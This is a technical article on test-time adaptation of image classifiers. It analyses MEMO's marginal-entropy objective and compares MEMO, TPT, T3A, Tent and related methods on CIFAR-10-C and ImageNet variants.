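MEMO (marginal entropy minimization with one test point) needs only the image it is classifying, whereas T3A needs a stream of test images to build its prototypes. MEMO makes altered copies of the image, called views, and changes the network so that its average prediction over the views becomes more confident. Zhang and colleagues designed MEMO for any network that outputs class probabilities and can be trained by gradient descent. The network does not need batch-normalisation layers or a special training procedure.

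### The algorithm

For a test image $x$ and a network with parameters $\theta$, MEMO works as follows:

1. It picks $B$ random alterations and applies each one to $x$, which gives $B$ views.
2. The network predicts class probabilities $p_i$ for each view, and MEMO averages them: $\bar p=\frac{1}{B}\sum_i p_i$.
3. MEMO computes the entropy of this average, $H(\bar p)=-\sum_k \bar p_k\log\bar p_k$, which is the marginal entropy.
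4. It takes one gradient step on all the network's parameters to lower the marginal entropy: $\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta H(\bar p)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
5. The adapted network classifies the original image $x$.
6. MEMO restores the old parameters $\theta$ before the next image arrives.

Augmentation averaging stops after step 2 and predicts the most probable class under $\bar p$. MEMO uses the augmented views only to compute the model update, then applies the updated model to the original image to make its prediction.

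The alterations come from AugMix, which applies short random chains of simple operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results with the original. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it needs only the image and produces varied views. AugMix deliberately leaves out operations that resemble the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, so MEMO does not adapt using alterations similar to those it is tested on. For a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues use 64 views and a learning rate of 0.00025. They also tried skipping the update whenever the marginal entropy was below half its maximum, but this did slightly worse on their validation images.

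If the network has batch-normalisation layers, MEMO by default also mixes their stored means and variances with those of the test image, using the formula of Schneider and colleagues with $N=16$. Zhang and colleagues write that this never lowered accuracy in their experiments, yet they switched it off for one large network because it did harm. The mixing can help on its own, so MEMO's results on a ResNet-50 combine the effects of the mixing and the gradient step.

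### Marginal entropy and the average of separate entropies

MEMO could have lowered the entropy of each view's prediction separately. That objective is the average of the views' entropies:

$$\ell_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)$$

It differs from the marginal entropy when the views disagree. The table gives both quantities for two views and two classes.

| Predictions for the two views | Average of the entropies | Marginal entropy |
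|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In the second row, the network makes a confident prediction for each view, but the two predictions are opposite. The average of their entropies is as low as in the first row, so minimizing it does not push the predictions to agree. The marginal entropy is at its maximum for two classes because the predictions average to (0.5, 0.5).

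Zhang and colleagues say that their objective cannot easily be split into a part for confidence and a part for agreement. An exact split does exist, and Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, derive it:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each view's prediction is from the mean prediction. It is zero when all views agree. In the second row of the table it is 0.368, the difference between 0.325 and 0.693.

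The third row shows a limitation. The objective depends only on the average prediction across views, so the marginal entropy is the same whether the network is completely undecided on both views or confidently predicts a different class for each.

### Which way the step moves the prediction

Lowering the marginal entropy strengthens whatever the average already favours. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, work out the gradient exactly. If $z_{jk}$ is the score of class $k$ for view $j$, before softmax, then gradient descent pushes it by an amount proportional to

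$$-\frac{\partial H(\bar p)}{\partial z_{jk}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{m}p_{jk}\,p_{jm}\,\log\frac{\bar p_k}{\bar p_m}$$

The sum runs over all classes $m$. The logarithm is positive when class $k$ has a higher average probability than class $m$, so for each pair of classes the push favours the one with the higher average. The product $p_{jk}\,p_{jm}$ is large only if the network gives both classes substantial probability on view $j$, so views on which it is nearly certain contribute almost nothing.

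Suppose two views have predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), which average to (0.55, 0.45). The formula gives a push towards class 1 of 0.009 for the first view and 0.016 for the second, with equal pushes away from class 2. If the scores could change freely, a step of size 10 would change the predictions to (0.915, 0.085) and (0.256, 0.744). Their average would then be (0.586, 0.414), and the marginal entropy would fall from 0.688 to 0.678.

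The calculation doesn't use the true class, so this step improves the prediction if the image belongs to class 1 but makes the network more confident in a mistake if it belongs to class 2. An average of (0.45, 0.55) would have produced a step of the same size in the opposite direction.

MEMO can still correct errors, because the prediction for the original image and the average prediction over its augmented views may favour different classes. Suppose the unadapted network gives the original image probabilities of (0.48, 0.52), so it predicts class 2, while the average over the views is (0.55, 0.45). The update pushes the predictions for the views towards class 1. Because the original image resembles the views, its prediction will probably move the same way and may change to class 1. This usually corrects an error only if the average already favours the right class, in which case augmentation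 averaging would also have been right. If the original prediction is right and the average is wrong, a small update may leave the prediction unchanged, whereas augmentation averaging would give the wrong answer.

In practice, scores cannot change independently, because one change to the parameters affects every class and every view at once. When Sukumar and Thayasiyam tuned CLIP's text prompt, a score moved in the direction the objective pushed it only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The formula describes what the objective rewards much better than it predicts how a single update will change a particular score.

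The step also may not bring the views closer together. Zhang and colleagues argue that marginal entropy encourages agreement because it is lowest when all views give the same confident prediction, but MEMO takes only one step towards that minimum. With three classes, suppose the average is (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) for cat, dog and truck, while one view gives (0.05, 0.60, 0.35). Most of that view's probability is on dog and truck, and dog has a higher average probability than truck. Leaving out the factor $1/B$, the push on the view's score for dog is 0.17 and on its score for cat only 0.03, so the view moves mostly towards dog even though cat has the highest average probability. Sukumar and Thayasiyam constructed a case with three views and four classes in which disagreement rises very slightly as marginal entropy falls. One step lowers the marginal entropy from 1.0714 to 1.0699 and raises the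 disagreement term from 0.3709 to 0.3714.

### Why more confidence might mean more accuracy

Zhang and colleagues justify making the model more confident with an assumption from semi-supervised learning, or training with few labels. The assumption is that the true boundaries between classes lie where data are sparse. For example, few pictures fall halfway between a cat and a dog. A network's entropy is highest near its own boundaries. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025) explain in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* that lowering entropy therefore pushes those boundaries away from the data and towards the sparse regions.

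A one-dimensional case shows when this works. Suppose a network has a single feature and calls everything below 0 a cat and everything above 0 a dog. Fog raises the feature's value in every image, so cats now lie between −0.6 and 0.2 and dogs between 1.4 and 2.2. The boundary at 0 now falls within the cats' range, and the sparse region is the gap from 0.2 to 1.4. Moving the boundary into the gap would classify every animal correctly. It would also lower the entropy, since no image would lie close to the boundary.

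Moving the boundary below −0.6 would also take it out of the cats, but the model would then classify every cat as a dog. With a whole batch of images, the cats still on the correct side can outweigh the others and pull the boundary the right way. MEMO has only one image. If that image is a cat at 0.1, making the model more confident in its prediction moves the boundary the wrong way. This can reverse only if enough of the image's views fall on the cat side. The sparse-boundary assumption is about many images, and one image with its views gives little evidence of where the gap is.

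### Results on CIFAR-10 and its variants

Zhang and colleagues first tested MEMO on small photographs in ten classes. They used the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of about 2,000 images made to match it. They also used CIFAR-10-C, averaging the results over all corruptions and all five strengths. The base model was a ResNet-26 with group normalisation, which normalises each image separately and stores no training statistics. MEMO's CIFAR results therefore involve no mixing of batch-normalisation statistics.

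The MEMO paper compares MEMO with augmentation averaging on the same kind of views and with test-time training (TTT), a 2020 method. TTT trains the network on a second task, recognising how far an image has been rotated, and continues training on that task with each test image. The TTT figures come from the original TTT paper.

| Method | Error, CIFAR-10 (%) | Error, CIFAR-10.1 (%) | Error, CIFAR-10-C (%) |
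|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, no adaptation | 9.2 | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| Augmentation averaging | 7.3 | 14.8 | 19.9 |
| MEMO | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Network trained for TTT, no adaptation | 8.1 | 16.7 | 22.8 |
| TTT | 7.9 | 15.9 | 21.5 |

MEMO improves on the unadapted network by 1.9 to 3.7 points, more than TTT improves on its own starting point. But augmentation averaging, which leaves the network unchanged, gains almost as much. It matches MEMO on CIFAR-10 and gains 2.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 2.9 for MEMO. On CIFAR-10.1 the two differ by 0.1 points, or about two images.

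Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptation is useful when the shift is more prominent, and their detailed results support this. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, MEMO's advantage over augmentation averaging is 0.1 points at the mildest strength and 0.7 at the most severe. Most of the advantage comes from a few corruptions. The next table gives errors at the most severe strength.

| Corruption | No adaptation (%) | Augmentation averaging (%) | MEMO (%) |
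|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 29.7 | 32.9 | 28.3 |
| Defocus blur | 24.1 | 28.3 | 26.4 |
| Zoom blur | 24.1 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| Motion blur | 24.5 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 48.4 | 43.4 | 43.5 |
| Impulse noise | 50.3 | 42.9 | 43.3 |
| JPEG compression | 28.3 | 21.7 | 21.7 |

The first four rows account for about four-fifths of MEMO's total advantage at this strength. In all four, augmentation averaging does worse than no adaptation, probably because it predicts from augmented views, and augmentation removes more detail from images that have already lost much of it. MEMO predicts from the original image and so avoids part of the damage. However, it still does worse than the unadapted network on the three kinds of blur, and slightly worse than averaging on the two kinds of noise shown. These results contradict the paper's statement that MEMO consistently improves on both baselines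 across all corruption types.

The choice of alterations makes only a small difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced AugMix with random crops and horizontal flips, the errors were 7.2%, 14.6% and 20.2%, which is slightly better on the first two test sets and 0.6 points worse on CIFAR-10-C.

### Testing the parts of the objective

To find out whether confidence or agreement matters more, Zhang and colleagues replaced the marginal entropy with two other objectives and kept the other settings. One is the average of the separate entropies, which rewards confidence only. The other is pairwise cross-entropy, which compares every view's prediction with every other's:

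$$\ell_{\text{pair}}=\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\Bigl(-\sum_k p_{ik}\log p_{jk}\Bigr)$$

| Objective | Error, CIFAR-10 (%) | Error, CIFAR-10.1 (%) | Error, CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal entropy (MEMO) | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Average of the entropies | 7.6 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Pairwise cross-entropy | 7.6 | 15.3 | 20.0 |

Pairwise cross-entropy rewards confidence as well as agreement, although the MEMO paper presents it as encouraging only agreement. Two views that both predict (0.5, 0.5) score 0.693, while two that both predict (0.9, 0.1) score 0.325, so minimizing it favors confident predictions. It differs from marginal entropy in penalizing disagreement much more heavily. The contradictory pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) scores 2.083 under pairwise cross-entropy and 0.693 under marginal entropy. The experiment therefore doesn't test agreement alone, but it does suggest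 that a very heavy penalty for disagreement does not help.

The comparison with the average of the entropies is cleaner, because it removes only the disagreement term. Without that term, results are worse by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points on CIFAR-10-C, and unchanged on CIFAR-10.1. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with a small robust vision transformer, marginal entropy was better by 0.6 in mCE on ImageNet-C and by 0.4 points on ImageNet-R, but worse by 0.1 points on ImageNet-A. Most of the gain therefore remains without any reward for agreement. The paper gives no error bars, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

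### Why MEMO resets after every image

A network can reach zero marginal entropy by predicting the same class for every image with complete confidence. Tent limits this risk by updating few parameters, but MEMO updates all of them. MEMO seems to avoid this outcome because it takes a single small step for each image and then discards the update.

Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping MEMO's changes to the model from one image to the next. In these preliminary experiments, MEMO tended to predict one class with maximal confidence whatever the input. They suggest that updating only the batch-normalisation parameters, or penalising large changes to the original network, might prevent this.

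This can happen because each gradient step raises the score of the class that leads for the current image. All images share the same parameters, so the step can also raise that class's score slightly for later images. The class then leads more often, so further steps raise its score again. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, study a related process in models like CLIP, using the average entropy over a batch of different images. They prove that once a class ranks first for every image in the batch, its average probability is at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the batch's average entropy. The bound is 0.61 at $L=0.5$ and 0.90 at $L=0.1$, and as the entropy approaches zero, that class takes all the probability. They also show that an entropy step raises each image's leading score the most, so the ranking that starts the process tends to persist.

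Their result does not apply directly to MEMO, because MEMO's views all show the same image and should get the same label. Putting all the probability on one class is the intended outcome for a single image, and it becomes a failure only when the update carries over to other images.

### The same objective applied to CLIP's text prompt

*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, by Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), applies MEMO's objective to CLIP. The method, TPT, leaves both of CLIP's networks unchanged and adjusts only the words around the class name. The phrase "a photo of a" enters the text network as four vectors, one per word, which contain 2,048 numbers in all for the common versions of CLIP. TPT adjusts these numbers, and the resulting vectors need not correspond to real words.

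Ordinary prompt tuning learns such vectors from labelled training images, according to the survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025). TPT fits them to a single unlabelled test image. It makes 63 random crops, adds the original to get 64 views, averages the predictions for some of them, and takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of that average. CLIP then classifies the image with the new prompt, and TPT resets the prompt to "a photo of a" before the next image.

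TPT changes the class vectors but not the image's feature, so in effect it adjusts the classifier head, as T3A does. But T3A can change a single class's vector, while TPT changes a phrase that all classes share and so changes all their vectors together.

TPT's main addition to MEMO is a filter that Shu and colleagues call confidence selection. A random crop may contain only grass or sky, and averaging in its prediction would add noise. TPT therefore ranks the views by entropy and keeps the lowest tenth, about six of the 64:

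$$\bar p=\frac{1}{\rho B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\bigl[H(p_i)\le\tau\bigr]\,p_i,\qquad \rho=0.1$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one for views whose entropy is at most the cut-off $\tau$ and zero for the rest. This filter can change the direction of the step. Suppose one view gives class probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and three less confident views each give (0.35, 0.65). The average of all four is (0.49, 0.51), so the step would favour class 2, but it favours class 1 if only the most confident view is kept. This helps if the confident view is the one that shows the object. Like T3A's filter, this one still keeps confident mistakes, such as a crop of the background that CLIP mislabels with low entropy.

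Sukumar and Thayasiyam point out that TPT's filter keeps the most confident views, which contribute least to the gradient. The gradient on a view's scores depends on the products $p_{jk}\,p_{jm}$. For two classes, that product is 0.25 when the probabilities are equal, 0.09 at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.01 at (0.99, 0.01).

MEMO uses plain gradient steps for its ResNets, so an averaged prediction close to a tie produces a very small update. TPT uses AdamW, which rescales the gradient, and restarts it for every image. The first step after a restart depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient component, not its size. An averaged prediction of (0.501, 0.499) can therefore move the prompt about as far as one of (0.9, 0.1), even though the direction depends on a lead of only 0.002.

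Shu and colleagues chose to tune the prompt because changing CLIP's networks can damage what they learned from their very large training set. They tested this choice by using the objective, without the filter, to tune the whole model, the text network, the image network or only the prompt, with the best settings they found for each. Tuning the prompt gave the largest gain, and tuning the image network did worst.

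Adding the filter roughly doubled the gain. For the version of CLIP with a ResNet-50, average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet rose from 40.7% to 42.3% without the filter and to 43.9% with it. The filter helped MEMO less, raising the average accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 with MEMO from 33.7% to 34.7% on the same four test sets. Because the filter changes the averaged prediction as well as the update, these gains do not show that the gradient step helps. In Sukumar and Thayasiyam's tests, MEMO's step did not improve the averaged prediction in any of 54 configurations.

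Many later methods for CLIP keep this design and change one part. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt tuning as the most prominent branch of the methods that update parameters during use. DiffTPT, for example, adds views from an image generator, and HisTPT uses prompts from earlier images to make the updates more stable. R-TPT (Sheng and colleagues) is meant for images that an attacker has altered to fool the model. It drops the disagreement term and lowers only the average of the views' separate entropies. On altered images, the average prediction may be confidently wrong, and pulling the views towards it would spread the error.

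## Gains measured on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2

Zhang and colleagues tested MEMO on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A but not on ImageNet-V2. Iwasawa and Matsuo did not test T3A on any of the three, so the T3A figures come from a later paper that ran it as a baseline. Many adaptation methods raise the accuracy of ImageNet-trained classifiers by several points on ImageNet-R but hardly at all on ImageNet-V2. Results on ImageNet-A are harder to interpret because its creators chose images that were misclassified by one of the models researchers now test on it.

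### ImageNet-R

The table gives MEMO's original results as error rates in percent. RVT*-small is a small vision transformer designed to be robust. The methods in the last two columns use many test images, while the others use only the image they are classifying.

| Base model | No adaptation | Augmentation averaging | Batch-normalisation mixing | MEMO | Batch-normalisation adaptation, 256 images | Tent, online |
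|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 57.7 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| RVT*-small | 52.3 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 43.8 | 51.0 | 50.7 |

MEMO removed about 8% of each ResNet-50's errors and 16% of RVT*-small's, and it beat both simpler single-image methods, averaging and mixing, on all three models. On the ResNet-50s, its gain was close to the sum of theirs. On the standard ResNet-50, averaging gained 2.6 points, mixing gained 2.8, and MEMO, which includes the mixing, gained 5.1. On RVT*-small, the two simpler methods gained a total of 4.5 points and MEMO gained 8.5, so the gradient step probably adds more there.

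Tent beat MEMO on both ResNet-50s when it kept its updates across all 30,000 images. When Zhang and colleagues reset it after each batch of 64, its errors were 61.0% and 50.1%, higher than MEMO's. On RVT*-small, Tent helped only a little, and a version of Tent that updated every parameter raised the error to 74.1%. MEMO also updates every parameter but discards the changes after each image.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Tent on one image at a time, with batch-normalisation mixing and no altered views. Its errors were 60.0%, 50.7% and 50.9%. MEMO's error was 1.2 points lower than this version's on the standard ResNet-50 and 7.1 points lower on RVT*-small. The difference could come from MEMO's use of altered views, from its updating more parameters, or from both.

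Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their models chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes or only the 200 in ImageNet-R, but it was probably the 200. Their starting errors for the two ResNet-50s match those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who report an error of 7.9% for the standard ResNet-50 on ordinary images. That is too low for a choice among all 1,000 classes, where the model's error is 23.9%, based on the accuracy quoted in *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026).

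*Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports T3A's result in a comparison of six methods on ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, using batches of 64. The table shows accuracy in percent. ImageNet-Sketch, included for comparison, contains about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.

| Method | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-V2 | Ordinary ImageNet |
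|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.5 | 44.9 | 75.4 | 85.2 |
| T3A | 58.0 | 48.5 | 75.5 | – |
| LAME | 59.0 | 44.4 | 75.2 | – |
| Tent | 63.9 | 49.1 | 75.2 | 84.8 |
| CoTTA | 63.5 | 50.0 | 75.4 | 83.9 |
| SAR | 63.3 | 48.7 | 75.1 | 84.5 |
| FOA | 63.8 | 49.9 | 75.4 | 85.1 |

LAME changes only the output probabilities, so that similar images tend to get the same label. CoTTA trains the model to match the predictions of a slowly changing copy of itself. FOA, which Niu and colleagues introduced, adds three learned vectors to the transformer's input. It tests candidate values for these vectors instead of using gradient descent, and selects those that give low prediction entropy and feature statistics close to those of ordinary images.

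T3A lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.5 points, while the four methods below LAME in the table each gained about four points. A shortage of images can't be the main reason, since ImageNet-R averages 150 per class. Poor pseudo-labels aren't enough to explain the drop either, since T3A gained 3.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch, where the original head is even less accurate.

The variety of styles in ImageNet-R is a more likely explanation. Black-and-white sketches of one class differ from photographs in much the same way, so their average feature can be a good prototype. ImageNet-R mixes cartoons, embroidery, toys and sculptures of the same object, and the average of their features may resemble none of them. Jang and colleagues found the same weakness when a single average represented a whole class.

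Niu and colleagues do not say how many classes the model can predict on ImageNet-R either, and this number could affect T3A more than the unadapted model. If the model can predict all 1,000 classes, T3A will put some renditions into the support sets of the 800 classes that are not in the test set. The prototypes of those classes then move towards renditions, so T3A assigns more renditions to those classes.

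The highest ImageNet-R score for ViT-Base in these comparisons is 70.2%, a gain of 10.7 points. Deng, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Gradients for Test-Time Adaptation via Test-Time Training Layers*, reached it with MGTTA. This method updates the normalisation layers using a loss like FOA's, but first passes the gradients through a small network trained to make them more reliable. Without that network, the score was 67.2%, so the loss and ordinary updates account for most of the gain.

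Besides a trained model and test images, MGTTA needs a small network trained beforehand and feature statistics for its loss. Deng and colleagues trained the network on 128 unlabelled corrupted images, and the statistics come from a few ordinary ones. Tent's definition of fully test-time adaptation would exclude both requirements.

### ImageNet-A

Zhang and colleagues tested MEMO on six models. The table gives the errors in percent, with the better of averaging and MEMO in bold.

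| Base model | No adaptation | Augmentation averaging | Batch-normalisation mixing | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100.0 | **98.4** | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 96.1 | **93.5** | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-50 with MoEx and CutMix | 91.9 | 89.5 | 91.1 | **89.0** |
| RVT*-small | 73.9 | **68.9** | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 90.0 | **83.2** | 88.8 | 84.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 WSL | 54.9 | 49.1 | 58.9 | **43.2** |

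MoEx and CutMix combine parts of different images during training. ResNeXt-101 is a larger convolutional network, and its WSL version was first trained on billions of Instagram pictures. The paper does not state whether these models classified images into 200 or 1,000 classes.

MEMO lowered the error of all six models, but augmentation averaging, which leaves the model unchanged, lowered it further for four of them. Zhang and colleagues describe MEMO as the first adaptation method reported to improve results on ImageNet-A and as the best single-image method for a ResNet-50. The second claim depends on the ResNet-50 trained with MoEx and CutMix, where MEMO's error is half a percentage point lower than averaging's, a difference of about 38 of the 7,500 images.

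The first row is weak evidence about MEMO, because the filter removed every image that the standard ResNet-50 classified correctly, so its accuracy could only rise. MEMO's gain of 0.9 points is about 68 more images classified correctly, compared with about 45 for batch-normalisation mixing alone.

Such a small gain can be misleading, as results from methods that pool many test images show. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the four models on which Zhang and colleagues tested these methods.

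| Base model | Accuracy without adaptation (%) | Batch-normalisation adaptation, 256 images | Tent, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 3.9 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| ResNet-50 with MoEx and CutMix | 8.1 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| RVT*-small | 26.1 | −4.4 | −8.2 |

Both methods slightly improve the standard ResNet-50 but reduce the accuracy of the other three models, and models with higher original accuracy lose more points. With batch-normalisation adaptation, those three models lost between 17% and 25% of their original accuracy. The method may well have been just as harmful to the standard ResNet-50, which had too few correct answers for a loss to show.

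The two ResNet-50s with special training share an architecture with the models behind the filter, so they also start near zero. RVT*-small and the two ResNeXt models are a better test. MEMO gained 4.1, 5.7 and 11.7 points on them, and averaging gained 5.0, 6.8 and 5.8. These gains are too large to dismiss as a side effect of the filter, but only the WSL result is a clear reason to prefer MEMO, which leads there by 5.9 points, or about 440 images.

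Zhang and colleagues suggest that MEMO may work especially well with large-scale pretraining. The two ResNeXt models support this idea because they have the same architecture and differ in pretraining, but they are only one pair. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers switched off batch-normalisation mixing for the WSL model, where mixing alone had raised the error by 4.0 points, but kept it on for the plain ResNeXt-101.

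Deng and colleagues report higher accuracies on ImageNet-A with ViT-Base, but their baseline is almost certainly wrong. They report 0.1% for the unadapted model and 51.5% to 56.7% for six adaptation methods. The same unadapted model gets 59.5% on ImageNet-R. Tent works by making a model more confident in its predictions, so it is very unlikely to have raised accuracy from 0.1% to 52.9% if nearly all of those predictions were wrong. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so the most likely cause is that the predicted classes and the labels were numbered differently.

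Without a valid baseline, readers can't tell how much any of the six methods gained, or whether they all did. The error also affects the average over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, which is listed as 34.8% for the unadapted model and 60.1% for MGTTA. Comparisons among the adapted models may still be sound. MGTTA scored 56.7%, compared with 54.1% for DeYO, a method that filters out unreliable images, and 52.9% for Tent. This paper also includes T3A as a baseline, but only for ImageNet-C.

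### ImageNet-V2

In Niu and colleagues' tests, no method changed accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by more than 0.3 points. T3A had the best score, 75.5% against 75.4% for the unadapted model, a difference of about ten images. With the same model, Tent gained 4.4 points on ImageNet-R and lost 0.2 on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-V2 covers all 1,000 classes, so the number of classes is not in doubt here.

The contrast makes sense given how these methods work. Tent and SAR adjust the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, and FOA moves the average features back towards those of ordinary images. These corrections apply to every image, so they help when the test images differ from the training images in a common way. Most renditions share such a difference because they lack the textures and lighting of photographs. ImageNet-V2 consists of ordinary photographs, and no single correction would help with both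 a partly hidden dog and an unusual teapot. The lower accuracy on this dataset seems to come largely from individual pictures like these that are harder to recognise.

The lack of gain on ImageNet-V2 probably isn't due to its smaller size, 157 batches of 64 images compared with 469 for ImageNet-R. Deng and colleagues let Tent adapt to only the first 100 of ImageNet-C's 782 batches and then froze the model. Its average accuracy was still 57.4%, compared with 55.5% without adaptation. If ImageNet-V2 had a shift like ImageNet-C's, 157 batches should have been enough to show some gain.

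T3A has a further difficulty on ImageNet-V2, which has only ten images per class. Halfway through the test, a typical support set holds the original weight vector and about five features from earlier images. Niu and colleagues let each support set hold 20 members, a number they chose for its accuracy on ImageNet-C. Most support sets therefore never fill up on ImageNet-V2, and the entropy filter removes almost nothing. Since the original head misclassifies about a quarter of the images, many support sets will keep mislabelled features.

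Small support sets also make it harder for T3A to change an answer, because each image's own feature counts as evidence for its pseudo-label. Suppose the original head assigns an image to class A. Let $a$ be the average cosine similarity between its feature and the $n$ other members of that class's set, and let $b$ be the average similarity to the members of class B's set. The feature's similarity to itself is 1, so T3A changes the answer to B only if

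$$b>\frac{na+1}{n+1},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad b-a>\frac{1-a}{n+1}$$

For $a=0.5$, the table shows how much more similar the feature must be to class B.

| Other members in class A's set | Lead that class B needs |
|---|---|
| 1 (only the original weight vector) | 0.250 |
| 6 (typical halfway through ImageNet-V2) | 0.071 |
| 19 (a full set of 20) | 0.025 |

T3A is therefore unlikely to correct the prediction for the first image in each class, and even halfway through, class B needs nearly three times the lead it would need against a full set. With more images per class, the filter would also remove many uncertain features before they could reinforce their own predicted labels. As a result, T3A's prototypes mostly give the same predictions as the original head on ImageNet-V2.

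Niu and colleagues' results cannot show whether this problem or the lack of a common shift explains the missing gain on ImageNet-V2, because the other methods did not gain there either. Results with CLIP help distinguish the two explanations, since several CLIP methods do improve on ImageNet-V2.

### CLIP results from 2026

Huang and colleagues ran 23 adaptation methods on the same version of CLIP, using one codebase, TTABC. The table gives percent accuracy for CLIP without adaptation and with TPT, TDA and TPS, which learns a small shift for each class's text vector.

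| Method | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.72 | 60.86 | 47.87 | 73.98 | 46.08 |
| TPT | 68.85 | 63.06 | 52.12 | 76.52 | 47.94 |
| TDA | 68.43 | 61.52 | 48.83 | 75.06 | 48.57 |
| TPS | 70.29 | 64.01 | 58.44 | 79.30 | 50.28 |

TPS had the highest accuracy of all 23 methods on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, it led DoTA, which keeps running statistics for each class, by 0.01 points, or a single image. Two variants of TPT, HisTPT and C-TPT, were no more accurate than unadapted CLIP on any of the three datasets. The other 21 methods were all more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and 19 of them were also more accurate on ImageNet-V2.

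Without adaptation, CLIP has an error of 26.0% on ImageNet-R, lower than any adapted model in the MEMO experiments (RVT*-small with MEMO has 43.8%). The best method depends on the base model. Tent raised CLIP's average accuracy over the four shifted sets by only 0.35 points, far less than it raised ViT-Base's accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

TPT gained 2.20 points on ImageNet-V2 and 2.13 on ordinary ImageNet. Because it improved CLIP by about the same amount on both, the ImageNet-V2 gain is not a gain against a shift, and its conflict with Niu and colleagues' results is only apparent. ViT-Base had learned its classes from ImageNet's labels, whereas CLIP's class vectors come from short phrases that nobody fitted to ImageNet images, which leaves CLIP more room to improve even on ordinary images.

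Ordinary ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 have the same 1,000 classes and the same kind of photographs, but ImageNet has 50 test images per class and ImageNet-V2 has ten. If having few images limits methods that store features, those methods should gain less on ImageNet-V2, while methods that use only the current image should gain about the same on both. The next table gives the gains, in points, for some of the methods that Huang and colleagues tested.

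| Method | What it uses | Gain on ordinary ImageNet | Gain on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | Current image | +2.13 | +2.20 |
| MTA | Current image | +2.30 | +2.31 |
| TDA | Earlier images too | +1.71 | +0.66 |
| ECALP | Earlier images too | +3.46 | +1.41 |
| OGA | Earlier images too | +1.64 | −0.22 |
| OnZeta | Earlier images too | +4.40 | +2.48 |
| BCA | Earlier images too | +1.42 | +2.22 |

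MTA combines the features of many views of one image. ECALP spreads labels between similar images, OGA and BCA maintain statistics for each class, and OnZeta estimates how common each class is. Huang and colleagues put the last four, along with TDA, in a group of eight methods that keep CLIP's parameters fixed and store information from the test images. All of them except BCA gained less on ImageNet-V2 than on ordinary ImageNet. The group's average gain was 2.39 points on ordinary ImageNet and 1.28 on ImageNet-V2.

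This is fairly good evidence that ten images per class are too few for methods of this kind. It applies only indirectly to T3A, which Huang and colleagues did not test. Having so few images should reduce T3A's accuracy at least as much, because T3A replaces the original class vectors, while TDA keeps them and adds to their scores.

### Different scores for the same method

Shu and colleagues reported 54.77% for TPT on ImageNet-A with this version of CLIP, while Huang and colleagues got 52.12%. The unadapted model scores 47.87%, so TPT's gain is 6.90 points by the first figure and 4.25 by the second. The two figures differ by 2.65 points, or about 200 images, which is nearly three times TDA's whole gain on the set.

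A new method that beats TPT by two points on ImageNet-A may do so because of the settings its developers used for TPT. Huang and colleagues found that TPT's accuracy varied by 5.3 points between the best and worst learning rates they tried, and that AugMix, a common choice for making the views, was not always better than simple random crops. Comparisons within TTABC avoid part of this problem because every method shares the same code, although each still has its own settings.

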